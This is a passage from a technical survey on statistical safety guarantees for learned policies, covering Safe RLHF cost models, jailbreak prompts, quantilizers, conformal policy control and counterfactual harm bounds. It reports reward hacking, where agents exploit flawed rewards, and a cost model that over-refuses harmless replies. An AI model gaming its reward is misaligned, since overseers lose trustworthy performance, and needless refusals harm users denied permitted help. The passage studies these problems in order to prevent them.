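Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, measured how often cost models' judgments differ from people's. They collected replies to 1,000 prompts from Safe RLHF and their own method, CS-RLHF. Each method's cost model then scored all the replies, and human experts reviewed them.

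| Replies from | Cost model | Rated safe | Of these, unsafe according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

Most of the errors by Safe RLHF's cost model were safe replies scored as unsafe. The experts found at least 714 of Safe RLHF's replies safe, but the cost model scored only 86 of them as safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this partly to sensitive words. For example, the cost model gave an unsafe score to a reply that advised calling a locksmith instead of picking a lock. Such errors make a model less helpful but not more dangerous.

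The last column shows a more serious problem for a guarantee. Of the replies that a cost model rated safe, the experts judged between 6% and 9% unsafe, and the better cost model did no better on this measure. Even with a certificate that every reply scores as safe, that many could still be harmful. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers were testing a rival's method with their own prompts and reviewers.

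They also give a structural reason for the excess caution. For k replies to one prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Even two harmless replies must be ranked, and the worse one can end up with a positive score. They construct an example with five replies where this happens. HC-RLHF's cost model uses only the rankings, without safety labels.

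CS-RLHF replaces the rankings with a classifier trained on 2,500 replies labelled safe or unsafe. The "certifiable" in its title refers to a theorem showing that if a fixed penalty on violations is large enough, the best solution exceeds the cost limit by at most a chosen ε. This bound has no confidence level, assumes that training finds the best solution, and still applies to the average learned cost.

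### New kinds of prompt

The HC-RLHF guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test set. The researchers point out that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts may become more common. Suppose a model's mean cost is −8 on ordinary prompts and +30 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. If 1% of the test prompts are jailbreaks, the overall mean is −7.6 and the model passes easily at τ = 0, even though it gives harmful replies to jailbreaks. Once jailbreaks exceed about 21% of prompts, the overall mean is above 0.

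The evidence on how well the training carries over to unseen prompts is mixed. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts. According to CS-RLHF's cost model, Safe RLHF gave unsafe replies to 98 of them and CS-RLHF to 14.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which reply was less harmful. Safe RLHF's reply was less harmful than the reference model's in 68% of comparisons and more harmful in 12%. The best version of RAD won 30% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 21% and tied the rest, and the results varied by a few points between training runs. These comparisons suggest that some of the improvement carries over to new prompts, but they only compare models with each other and don't measure how often any of them causes harm.

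### Learning what to avoid from bad records

People can also label whole episodes. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a large log of successful behaviour that varies in safety, such as records of human driving, and a small set of episodes marked as bad, such as drivers running red lights. Neither set contains rewards or harm measurements. An earlier method, SafeDICE, uses the same kind of data but assumes every episode in the large log is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

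OSIL trains a cost model, again with the Bradley–Terry formula, to give marked episodes a higher total cost than episodes from the large log. It then imitates the large log as closely as it can while keeping the expected cost below a limit b. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the return satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) · √KL_max

where π_U is the policy that produced the large log, ε is the largest difference that a single action can make to the return, and KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and a divergence of 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.4. The algorithm controls the average divergence instead of the largest, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. In simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, the researchers report that OSIL outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. The limit on cost comes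 without a confidence level.

In the two-drug example, suppose the hospital marks the 28 records with severe harm in its log of 10,000. Drug B accounts for 20 of these, or 71%, but only 20% of the log. The formula alone would set B's cost above A's by the logarithm of the ratio of their harm rates, ln 10 = 2.3. OSIL's costs must lie between 0 and 1, so it learns a cost of 1 for B and 0 for A.

The scores would be the same if B severely harmed half of its patients and A severely harmed one in twenty, so a limit of b = 0.2 does not correspond to any particular rate of harm. But because the clinicians' own average score is 0.2, the limit does stop the new policy from prescribing B more often than they do.

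## Rare harms and bounds from staying close to the human policy

A hospital that records severe harm doesn't need the list of unsafe states or the learned score. It can count harmed patients in the log and put a confidence bound on the harm rate, as it does for the success rate. But severe harm is rare, partly because careful clinicians prevent it.

### How much data a rare harm needs

Suppose n patients took a drug and none of them suffered severe harm. If the true rate is h, the chance of this is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of h at which this chance falls to 5%:

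(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h ≈ 3/n

After 300 harm-free patients, the true rate could still be 1%.

In the drug example, only the patients who received B provide information about harm under "always B". Showing with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below the clinicians' 0.0028 takes about 1,070 B patients with no severe harms. Because 20% of patients receive B, the log must hold about 5,350 patients. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million patients takes about 3 million harm-free B patients, which requires a log of about 15 million patients.

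A safe drug can fail this test. If B were as safe as A, with a harm rate of 0.001, a group of 1,070 B patients would be free of harm only 34% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs about 3,750 B patients, and B passes if at most five of them are harmed. The log must then contain nearly 19,000 patients. In the actual example, B harms one patient in a hundred, and the test almost always rejects it, as it should.

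These figures come from counting harms directly. General-purpose bounds for importance-weighted returns need more patients. With no harm in the log, the concentration inequality that Thomas and colleagues used in 2015 needs about 15,400 patients to reach 0.0028, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 4.8 million.

The approximate bounds fail in the opposite direction. If the log contains no harm, every weighted value is zero, so the t-test and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of exactly zero. A log of 100 patients has about 20 on B, and there is an 82% chance that none of them suffered severe harm. A t-test on such a log would wrongly certify that "always B" causes no severe harm.

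The clinicians' caution also reduces the evidence in the log. If they gave B to 1% of patients instead of 20%, the hospital would need 107,000 logged patients to find 1,070 on B. If they never prescribe a drug because they know it is dangerous, the log contains no record of harm from it.

### A bound that needs no record of harm

If the new policy behaves much like the clinicians, it cannot cause much more harm than they do. To make this precise, let H(τ) be the harm in trajectory τ, which must be zero or more. Suppose the new policy never makes a trajectory more than β times as likely as the baseline does, so that p_π(τ) ≤ β · p_πb(τ) for every τ. Then

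E_π[H] = Σ p_π(τ) · H(τ) ≤ Σ β · p_πb(τ) · H(τ) = β · E_πb[H]

The expected harm is therefore at most β times the baseline's. The density ratio p_π/p_πb is the importance weight, so an analyst can compute β from the two policies alone. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound also covers harms that nobody recorded or thought of. Neither δ nor the sample size appears in the bound.

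In the drug example, a policy that gives B to 40% of patients doubles the probability of B and lowers that of A, so β = 2.

| Share of patients given B | β | Return | Bound on severe harm | True rate of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.0042 | 0.0037 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.64 | 0.0056 | 0.0046 |
| 60% | 3 | 0.66 | 0.0084 | 0.0064 |
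| 100% | 5 | 0.70 | 0.0140 | 0.0100 |

The true rate stays below the bound because some of the clinicians' harm comes from A, which fewer patients now receive.

The bound guarantees that a policy is no worse than the baseline only when β = 1. Since the probabilities under each policy add up to 1, a policy with β = 1 must be identical to the baseline. For any other policy, the bound limits how much harm can increase but does not rule out an increase.

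This bound is tolerable for rare harms but useless for common outcomes. At β = 2, a harm that occurs in one in a million of the clinicians' patients occurs in at most two in a million under the new policy. Treatment failure occurs in 38% of the clinicians' patients, so the bound guarantees only that the new policy fails in at most 76%.

The ratio bound also doesn't get extra information out of the log. If no harm occurred among n logged patients, the clinicians' rate is at most about 3/n, so the bound for "always B" is 5 × 3/n = 15/n, the same as from counting the B patients alone. The advantage of the ratio bound is that it can use evidence about the clinicians' safety from outside the log, such as twenty years of hospital incident reports that establish the overall rate of severe harm without recording who received which drug.

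Over several decisions the ratios multiply, so a policy that doubles the probability of B at each of five visits has β = 32.

SPIBB also stays near the baseline, but it does not fix β in advance, because it can move all the freely optimized probability in a state onto one well-sampled action. Suppose clinicians saw 10,000 patients in one state, gave a certain drug to 25 of them, and used every other drug more often. With N∧ = 25, SPIBB may give that drug to every patient in that state, a ratio of 400. With a fixed N∧, a larger log allows larger ratios, because an action with a smaller baseline probability can pass the threshold. Even if none of the 25 patients suffered severe harm, the drug's rate of severe harm could be as high as 11%.

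### Quantilizers

One can construct the policy with the highest estimated reward for a given β by ranking the actions by estimated reward and, starting from the best, raising the probability of each to β times its baseline value until the probabilities add up to 1. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, called such a policy a quantilizer. It chooses at random from the top share q of the baseline's actions, so it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her work, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the baseline.

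In the drug example, clinicians prescribe B 20% of the time, so the top half of their decisions consists of all the B prescriptions plus A prescriptions that make up another 30% of the total. Drawing from this half gives B to 40% of patients, so the quantilizer with q = 0.5 is the β = 2 policy. With q = 0.2, it prescribes B to everyone.

Taylor's motive was that people rarely manage to write down everything they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, expresses this by splitting true performance into an explicit reward U, which the algorithm sees, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. Suppose I is never positive, and its average under the human policy is at least −k. Then a quantilizer's performance satisfies

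E[U + I] ≥ E[U] − k/q

where both averages are under the quantilizer. If a severe harm counts as much as w successes, k is 0.0028w in the drug example. The formula then guarantees an improvement on the clinicians only if w is below about 7.1, whatever the value of q. In fact, giving more patients B is an improvement for any w up to about 11.1. The difference arises because the formula allows for the possibility that all of the clinicians' harm comes from B.

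The formula can fail if I is sometimes positive. Suppose A has an unrecorded benefit worth 0.1 per patient and B an unrecorded harm of 0.4. For the clinicians these cancel, since 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, so k = 0 and the formula would put the hidden loss at zero. But the quantilizer with q = 0.5 has an average implicit reward of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.10. Carey proves that if the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the human policy has any guarantee. The harm bound still holds for B's harm alone, but it doesn't cover benefits that the new policy gives up.

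Carey trained quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring human episodes and tested them in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the explicit reward was for moving right, while the true aim was to reach the finish quickly. In a hopping robot task, the explicit reward was for leaning forward, while the true aim was to move forward and stay up. In a pinball game, the explicit reward was the score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, while the true reward penalized this trick. A reinforcement learning agent exploited the flaw in each task.

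The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on true reward in all three tasks. Compared with a network that imitated all the episodes, only the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of the hopping episodes was substantially better, and the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. These results only weakly support the guarantee, because a network trained on the best 1% of 3,835 episodes learns from only 38 of them and is not constrained to keep the ratio below 100.

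The method also needs a base distribution that people can trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where the choice is very likely to be safe. It then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Safe policy improvement partly answers this by using the behavior of a group of people already doing the job as its baseline.

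Another objection is that limiting how strongly a system optimizes will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this because such limits restrict the system's planning and execution uniformly. In the drug example, β = 2 yields only a quarter of the available gain. The cap would be just as tight if B were harmless, because it uses no information about which changes are dangerous.

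### Limits on average divergence

Many methods keep a policy near a reference by penalizing an average measure of difference instead of capping the ratio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio under the new policy. The chi-squared divergence averages its squared distance from 1 under the baseline:

χ² = E_πb[ (p_π/p_πb − 1)² ]

The two measures differ greatly in how much they allow the probability of a very rare action to increase. The policy that gives B to 40% of patients has a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.105. For each measure, the table shows how much another policy could raise the probability of an action that clinicians take once in a million patients without exceeding the same divergence.

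| Limit | Value | Highest allowed probability of the rare action | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (β) | 2 | 0.000002 | 2 times |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 500 times |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.105 | 0.012 | 12,000 times |

If a rare action is disastrous, only a limit on the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the human policy's keeps that action rare. A limit on chi-squared divergence controls the action's probability less well, but still far better than a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence.

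A chi-squared limit does give a guarantee about flawed rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies this divergence to reward hacking, in which a system raises a stand-in (or proxy) reward while the true reward falls. The underlying bound assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the baseline policy. If Δ is the change in average true reward when the new policy replaces the baseline, Δ̂ is the change in the proxy, and σ and σ̂ are the two rewards' standard deviations under the baseline, then

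Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ Δ̂/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the standardized true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with divergence χ² can gain at most √((1 − r²)χ²) from the remainder. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

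With r = 0.9 and χ² = 0.25, the proxy must rise by 0.22 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any true improvement. Raising the share of B to 40% increases the success rate by only 0.04 standard deviations, so the bound does not rule out a loss. Nobody can measure r directly either, because that would require the true reward, which people failed to write down.

In experiments on five tasks, *Correlated Proxies* found that penalizing the chi-squared divergence from the base policy often prevented reward hacking better than penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also compared penalizing differences in the probabilities of actions in each state with penalizing differences in occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancy penalty was consistently better. In a simulated blood glucose task, for example, it keeps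 the distribution of glucose levels close to the base policy's, while a penalty on actions allows small changes in dose at each step that can add up to glucose levels the base policy would rarely produce. For single decisions, the two penalties are the same.

### When the human policy is only an estimate

The harm bound is guaranteed to hold only if the analyst knows the baseline's probabilities. For clinicians, the ratio is usually calculated from a model of their behavior, and the true ratio can be much larger.

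Hidden information is one reason the limit can fail. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, clinicians gave B to only 4% of severely ill patients. A policy that gives B to 40% of everyone has a ratio of 2 when computed from the log, but its ratio for severely ill patients is 10. If B causes severe harm only in those patients, harm from B rises tenfold, even though the limit computed from the log was twofold.

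Another cause is that a learned model tends to give some probability to things people never do. Suppose a log of 10,000 patients contains no prescription of drug C. A common way to avoid zero probabilities is to add one imaginary patient for each drug, which gives C a probability of about 0.0001. A policy with β = 2 relative to this model can prescribe C to up to one patient in 5,000. If clinicians would really use C once in a million patients, the new policy can use it up to 200 times as often as they would. Neural networks that imitate people have a similar problem, because their output layers usually give every action a probability above zero. If the estimated reward for C is high, an optimizer tends to raise its probability to the limit.

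A count threshold handles unseen actions by forbidding them. Drawing the options from people instead of from a model addresses both problems. Suppose two randomly chosen clinicians each recommend a drug for the patient, and the patient receives B if either recommends it. A drug is at most twice as likely to be among two recommendations as to be a single clinician's choice, so β is at most 2 for every patient, regardless of what the clinicians can see or how likely they are to choose each drug. In the original example, 36% of patients would receive B, for a return of 0.636 and a severe harm rate of 0.0042. With hidden severity, 59% of mildly ill patients and 8% of severely ill patients would receive B. This method requires a second clinician's time for every patient.

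### Conformal Policy Control

The harm bound uses no data on harm, so it assumes the worst case for every action whose probability rises. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) instead uses recorded harm to decide how far a policy may move. Conformal methods derive statistical guarantees from a held-out sample without assuming a particular model of the data.

The method starts from a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π₁. The average harm of π₀ must be at or below a limit α that the user chooses, and π₁ can come from any training method. The deployed policy is a compromise that clips the ratio between them and then renormalizes:

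π^(β)(a|x) = min( π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ) / ψ

x is the situation, and ψ is the sum of the clipped probabilities, so dividing by it makes the result add up to 1. The compromise equals π₀ when β is small enough and π₁ when β is large enough.

To choose β, the method needs calibration data, which are records of the safe policy's actions and the harm that followed. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. Start with the smallest β. Give each record its importance weight under π^(β).
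2. Compute the weighted average harm, after adding one imaginary record that has the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight.
3. If the average is at most α, move to the next larger β and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last value that passed.

Searching upward from the most cautious β matters because the estimated harm can rise and fall as β changes, so taking the largest β with a low enough estimate would tend to select one whose harm is underestimated.

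### What renormalizing does to the ratio

Renormalizing divides each clipped probability by ψ, the total probability left after clipping. If clipping removes any probability, ψ is less than 1, so the ratio to the human policy can rise well above β, up to β/ψ. Suppose the optimized policy gives B to 99% of patients and A to 1%. At β = 2, clipping lowers B to 0.40 and leaves A at 0.01, so ψ = 0.41. Renormalizing then raises B to 0.40/0.41 = 0.976, about 4.9 times its probability of 0.20 under the human policy.

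| β | Share of patients given B | Actual ratio for B | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.0028 |
| 0.033 | 40% | 2.0 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 3.3 | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 97.6% | 4.9 | 0.0098 |
| 4.95 or more | 99% | 4.95 | 0.0099 |

A user who set β = 2 by hand, expecting harm to double at most, would get three and a half times the baseline's harm. The method's own guarantee is unaffected because it computes the weights from the renormalized policy, but the chosen β should not be read as the β of the harm bound. Giving the removed probability back to the safe policy, instead of renormalizing, would keep the ratio at or below β + 1.

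### The conformal guarantee

Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's expected harm is at most

α + max(α, ℓ_max − α) · ε

where ℓ_max is the largest possible harm. The term ε measures how much the chosen β changes, relative to its size, when one calibration record is replaced by another. The average in this guarantee is over both patients and calibration samples. It therefore has no δ, and in a particular hospital the harm may exceed the limit. In exchange, it needs less data. Suppose the limit is 0.0056, twice the clinicians' rate. If the estimate of harm equals its expected value, the policy that gives B to 40% of patients passes the check with about 2,000 calibration patients. A 95% upper bound under the normal approximation would need about 22,800.

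With rare harms, however, ε matters. Severe harm either happens or doesn't, so ℓ_max = 1, and with α = 0.0056 the extra term is almost equal to ε. It is therefore small relative to the limit only if ε is well below 0.0056. A sample of 2,000 patients contains only five or six severe harms on average, and one more or fewer can shift β noticeably.

The method also works poorly when the harm limit equals the baseline's own harm rate. With α = 0.0028 and 2,000 patients, the baseline fails the first check in about two thirds of samples because the method adds an imaginary harmed patient. The search then stops immediately and keeps the baseline, even if the optimized policy is safer.

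The guarantee further assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and that the user can compute the policies' probabilities. When the calibration data come from several rounds of deployment, the exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. They contrast their method, which can make an unsafe policy acceptable by clipping it, with the algorithms descended from the 2015 safety test, which certify a policy or reject it. At deployment, their method clips the policy by rejection sampling, which means drawing actions from one of the two policies and discarding some at random.

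### How Conformal Policy Control performed

The researchers ran four experiments. The first tested an extension of conformal risk control, the technique behind the method, on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. The algorithm chose a confidence threshold and removed claims that scored below it, to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. Over 25 random splits of the data, it kept that share at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. This experiment didn't involve clipping a policy.

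The others tested the full method. In one, a learner chose which records to label from three datasets, and some records were off limits. With α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the limit while prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the unrestricted learner. In another, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a simulated biological sequence design task. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. With α above 0.6, the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

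The last experiment compared the method with a standard constrained optimizer on a synthetic two-dimensional problem with α = 0.4. The standard optimizer exceeded the limit at all three settings the researchers tried. The controlled version stayed well below it and reached a similar or better reward.

These limits range from 20% to over 60%, and a violation wastes an evaluation. A limit of 0.28% on severe harm is far below the tested range, and at such low rates a few harmed patients would determine β. None of the three policy experiments used people as the safe policy, so they don't show what happens when π₀ is a model of clinicians. Hidden severity would also distort the calibration weights, as it does other importance weights, and the method could then choose a β that is too high.

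## Average harm and harm to individuals

The SPI guarantee on return, a cap on the rate of severe harm and the limit in Conformal Policy Control all apply to averages. A policy can satisfy all three while many people do worse than they would have under the baseline, provided enough others do better. "Always B" raises the success rate by eight percentage points over the clinicians' policy. That could mean 8% of patients gain and nobody loses, or 30% gain and 22% lose.

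### Harm compared with what would have happened

On the counterfactual definition, a new policy harms a person if they do worse under it than they would have under the baseline. A treatment that fails when the old one would have worked counts as harm, even if it causes no injury. The harm rate is the share of people the new policy harms.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula. They compare the action taken, a, with a default action, ā. For a patient with characteristics x and outcome y, the harm is

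h(a, x, y) = Σ_y\* P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y) }

Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced, and U is the patient's utility. The maximum limits harm to cases in which the default would have been better. Benefit is defined the same way for cases in which the default would have been worse. The researchers prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

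Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. If treatment 2 kills at random, half of the patients it kills would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0.10. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, although an algorithm that maximizes survival would rank the two equally. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the user's aversion to harm. Treatment 1 then scores higher for any positive λ.

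They also applied the method to a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. Compared with the dose that had the largest average effect, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. This calculation assumes that the random part of a patient's outcome would have been the same at any dose, an assumption that no trial can test.

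The main objection to the definition is that nobody sees both outcomes in the formula, because each patient receives only one treatment. Richens and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the full causal model, including how each patient would respond to each action. In their example, this knowledge comes from the description of the two treatments. A trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients survive and that 80% survive on either treatment.

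### Why the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 30%

The two-drug example has the same problem. Drug A succeeds in 60% of patients and drug B in 70%. Let h be the share of patients who would succeed only with A. The two success rates and h determine the size of every other group.

| Patients who would succeed with | Share | If h = 0 | If h = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either drug | 0.60 − h | 0.60 | 0.30 |
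| Only A | h | 0 | 0.30 |
| Only B | 0.10 + h | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Neither drug | 0.30 − h | 0.30 | 0 |

No share can be negative, so h is at least 0 and, because of the last row, at most 0.30. If h = 0, B works for everyone A would have helped and for another 10% of patients. If h = 0.30, every patient responds to at least one drug, and replacing A with B turns success into failure for 30% of patients.

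Even a perfect randomized trial cannot distinguish these cases. It gives A to a random group, of whom 60% succeed, and B to another random group, of whom 70% succeed. Both columns of the table are consistent with these results. A larger trial would give more precise estimates of the two success rates, but it would still show only one outcome per patient.

The clinicians already give B to a random 20% of patients, so switching to "always B" changes treatment only for the other 80%. The harm rate relative to their policy is therefore 0.8h, or between 0% and 24%. Among 10,000 patients, the switch adds a net 800 successes, while anywhere from 0 to 2,400 patients could lose a success.

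The uncertainty is much smaller for rare injuries. Severe harm affects 0.1% of patients on A and 1% on B, so the share of patients whom B would severely harm but A would not is between 0.9% and 1%. When almost all patients would have the same outcome under the baseline, the averages nearly determine how many patients the new policy would harm.

### Information that narrows the range

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible bounds when the analyst also knows each patient's characteristics x. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the success rates among patients with characteristics x, the share of these patients who succeed only with A is at least max{0, p_A(x) − p_B(x)} and at most min{p_A(x), 1 − p_B(x)}. Averaging each bound over all patients gives the range for the population.

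Suppose a blood marker divides the patients into two equal groups.

| Group | Success with A | Success with B | Share who succeed only with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Marker absent | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.30 |
| All patients | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

The marker shows that B is worse for at least 5% of patients. It also suggests a better policy: keep patients with the marker on A and give B to the others. That policy succeeds in 75% of patients. Compared with "always A", it may harm anywhere from none to 15% of patients.

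Kallus proves that the data determine the harm rate exactly only if, wherever the two policies differ, at least one of the treatments has an outcome that is certain. He therefore recommends reporting the range of harm rates consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. He also argues that a change with no average effect cannot be called harmless, since it might help a quarter of people and hurt another quarter.

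Clinicians' choices can also provide information when clinicians know things the trial didn't record. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain how to combine a trial with records of ordinary practice from the same population. Suppose clinicians choosing freely would give A to 40% of patients, of whom 90% succeed, and B to the rest, of whom 70% succeed. Their overall success rate is 78%. Since giving everyone B has a success rate of only 70%, at least 8% of patients must succeed only with A.

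The trial then shows who these patients are likely to be. B succeeds in 70% of all trial patients and in 70% of those for whom clinicians would choose it, so it must also succeed in 70% of those for whom they would choose A. In that group, A's success rate is 20 percentage points higher. We can learn this from the clinicians' choices only because those choices depend on the patient, unlike the random choices in the original example.

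### Conformal Policy Learning

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, accept that the harm rate is unknowable and design a treatment rule that limits it in the worst case. The rule decides whether a new person should receive a treatment instead of a fixed control. Both the treatment and the outcome must be binary. If π̂ is the learned rule, the guarantee is

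Pr( Y(π̂(X)) < Y(control) ) ≤ α

For a trial that gave half of the patients drug A (the control) and the other half drug B (the treatment), CPL works as follows.

1. Use part of the data to train models that predict success with each drug, and set the rest aside for calibration.
2. Mark every calibration patient who failed on B or succeeded on A as a "suspect". If B would harm a patient, that patient is a suspect whichever drug they received. Many suspects would not be harmed.
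3. For each type of patient, keep only the calibration patients who received the drug that the models predict will produce fewer suspects. Jin and Egami call this selective calibration.
4. Give each patient a score, equal to the predicted gain from B divided by the largest harm rate consistent with the predictions.
5. For a new patient, compute p = (1 + the number of kept suspects with at least as high a score) / (1 + the number of kept patients). Give B if p ≤ α and the models predict that B is better.

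With 2,000 calibration patients in the marker example, the method keeps 500 patients with the marker who received B and 500 without it who received A. Of those who received A, 150 succeeded and are suspects. A new patient without the marker therefore has p = 151/1,001, or about 0.15, and patients with the marker have p = 0.25. If α is 0.20, the new patient receives B and patients with the marker stay on A.

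The proof compares p with the value it would have if the analyst knew which calibration patients B would harm. That ideal p-value is at most α with probability at most α, because a new patient is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The suspects include everyone B would harm, so if B would harm the new patient, the computed p is at least as large as the ideal one. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong, but bad predictions make the rule less useful.

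The probability is over both the calibration data and the new person, so a particular hospital's rule may exceed the limit, as with Conformal Policy Control. The guarantee also averages over everyone, including people who stay on the control. If α = 0.20 in the marker example, half of the patients receive B, and up to 30% of that half could be people who would have succeeded only with A.

CPL assumes that new patients come from the same population as the data, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that there is no hidden confounding. If the treatment probabilities are known but unequal, the method reweights the calibration patients. If the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, the guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and only if either the estimated probabilities or the outcome models become accurate.

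Protecting against the worst case can mean withholding a treatment that harms no one. Without the marker, every patient looks the same and p is about 0.30, so at α = 0.05 nobody receives B. Breaking ties at random would allow about one patient in six to receive it.

In simulations with 500 to 2,000 people and α = 0.10, Jin and Egami made harm as common as the success rates allowed. CPL kept the average harm rate over 200 runs at or below the limit. Three other methods far exceeded it, including one that assumes the two outcomes are not negatively correlated, which was false in these simulations. With estimated treatment probabilities and α = 0.05, CPL moderately exceeded the limit in a setting designed to make both of its models wrong.

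They also used data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, while a control group had a neutral conversation with it. Success meant a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards, so a person was harmed if they would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The limit was α = 0.025, and the test set contained 667 people.

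| Rule | People treated | Estimated success rate | Estimated upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| CPL, maximizing success | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| CPL, maximizing the number treated | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |

CPL kept most of the benefit. The evidence that it met the limit is weaker, because the estimate of 2.5% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The experiment could not count the people actually harmed, so the last column estimates only how many there could have been.

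### Penalizing harm over several decisions

CPL makes one decision per person. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) consider a sequence of decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and motivate their method with four imaginary patients who twice choose between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries have a worse result than medication would have had. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate to one quarter.

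Their method has two stages. The first estimates, for each logged decision, the probability that the chosen action gives a worse immediate outcome than a reference action, and subtracts β times this probability from the outcome. The user chooses the penalty β, which is unrelated to the ratio limit in the harm bound. The second stage applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline method, to the adjusted outcomes. It repeatedly trains a function to predict the adjusted return of each action, then recommends the action with the highest predicted return.

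The first stage needs the joint distribution of two outcomes that nobody sees together. Li and colleagues supply it with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. For normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate of action a relative to a′ is

Φ( (r(a′) − r(a)) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r is the mean outcome, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and ρ is their correlation. The analyst has to choose ρ, because the data contain no information about it. Suppose the new action is better by 2 points on average and both standard deviations are 5.

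| Assumed correlation ρ | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 42% |
| 0 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 0% |

All five rows fit the same data. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

They prove two bounds. The first limits the regret, which is how far the learned policy's penalized return falls below that of π\*, the best policy for the chosen β. With high probability, the regret is at most

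R = 4ε√d / (λ₀(1 − γ)²) + 2CdMκ ln n / (λ₀(1 − γ)³√n) + 2γᴷ(M + β) / (1 − γ)²

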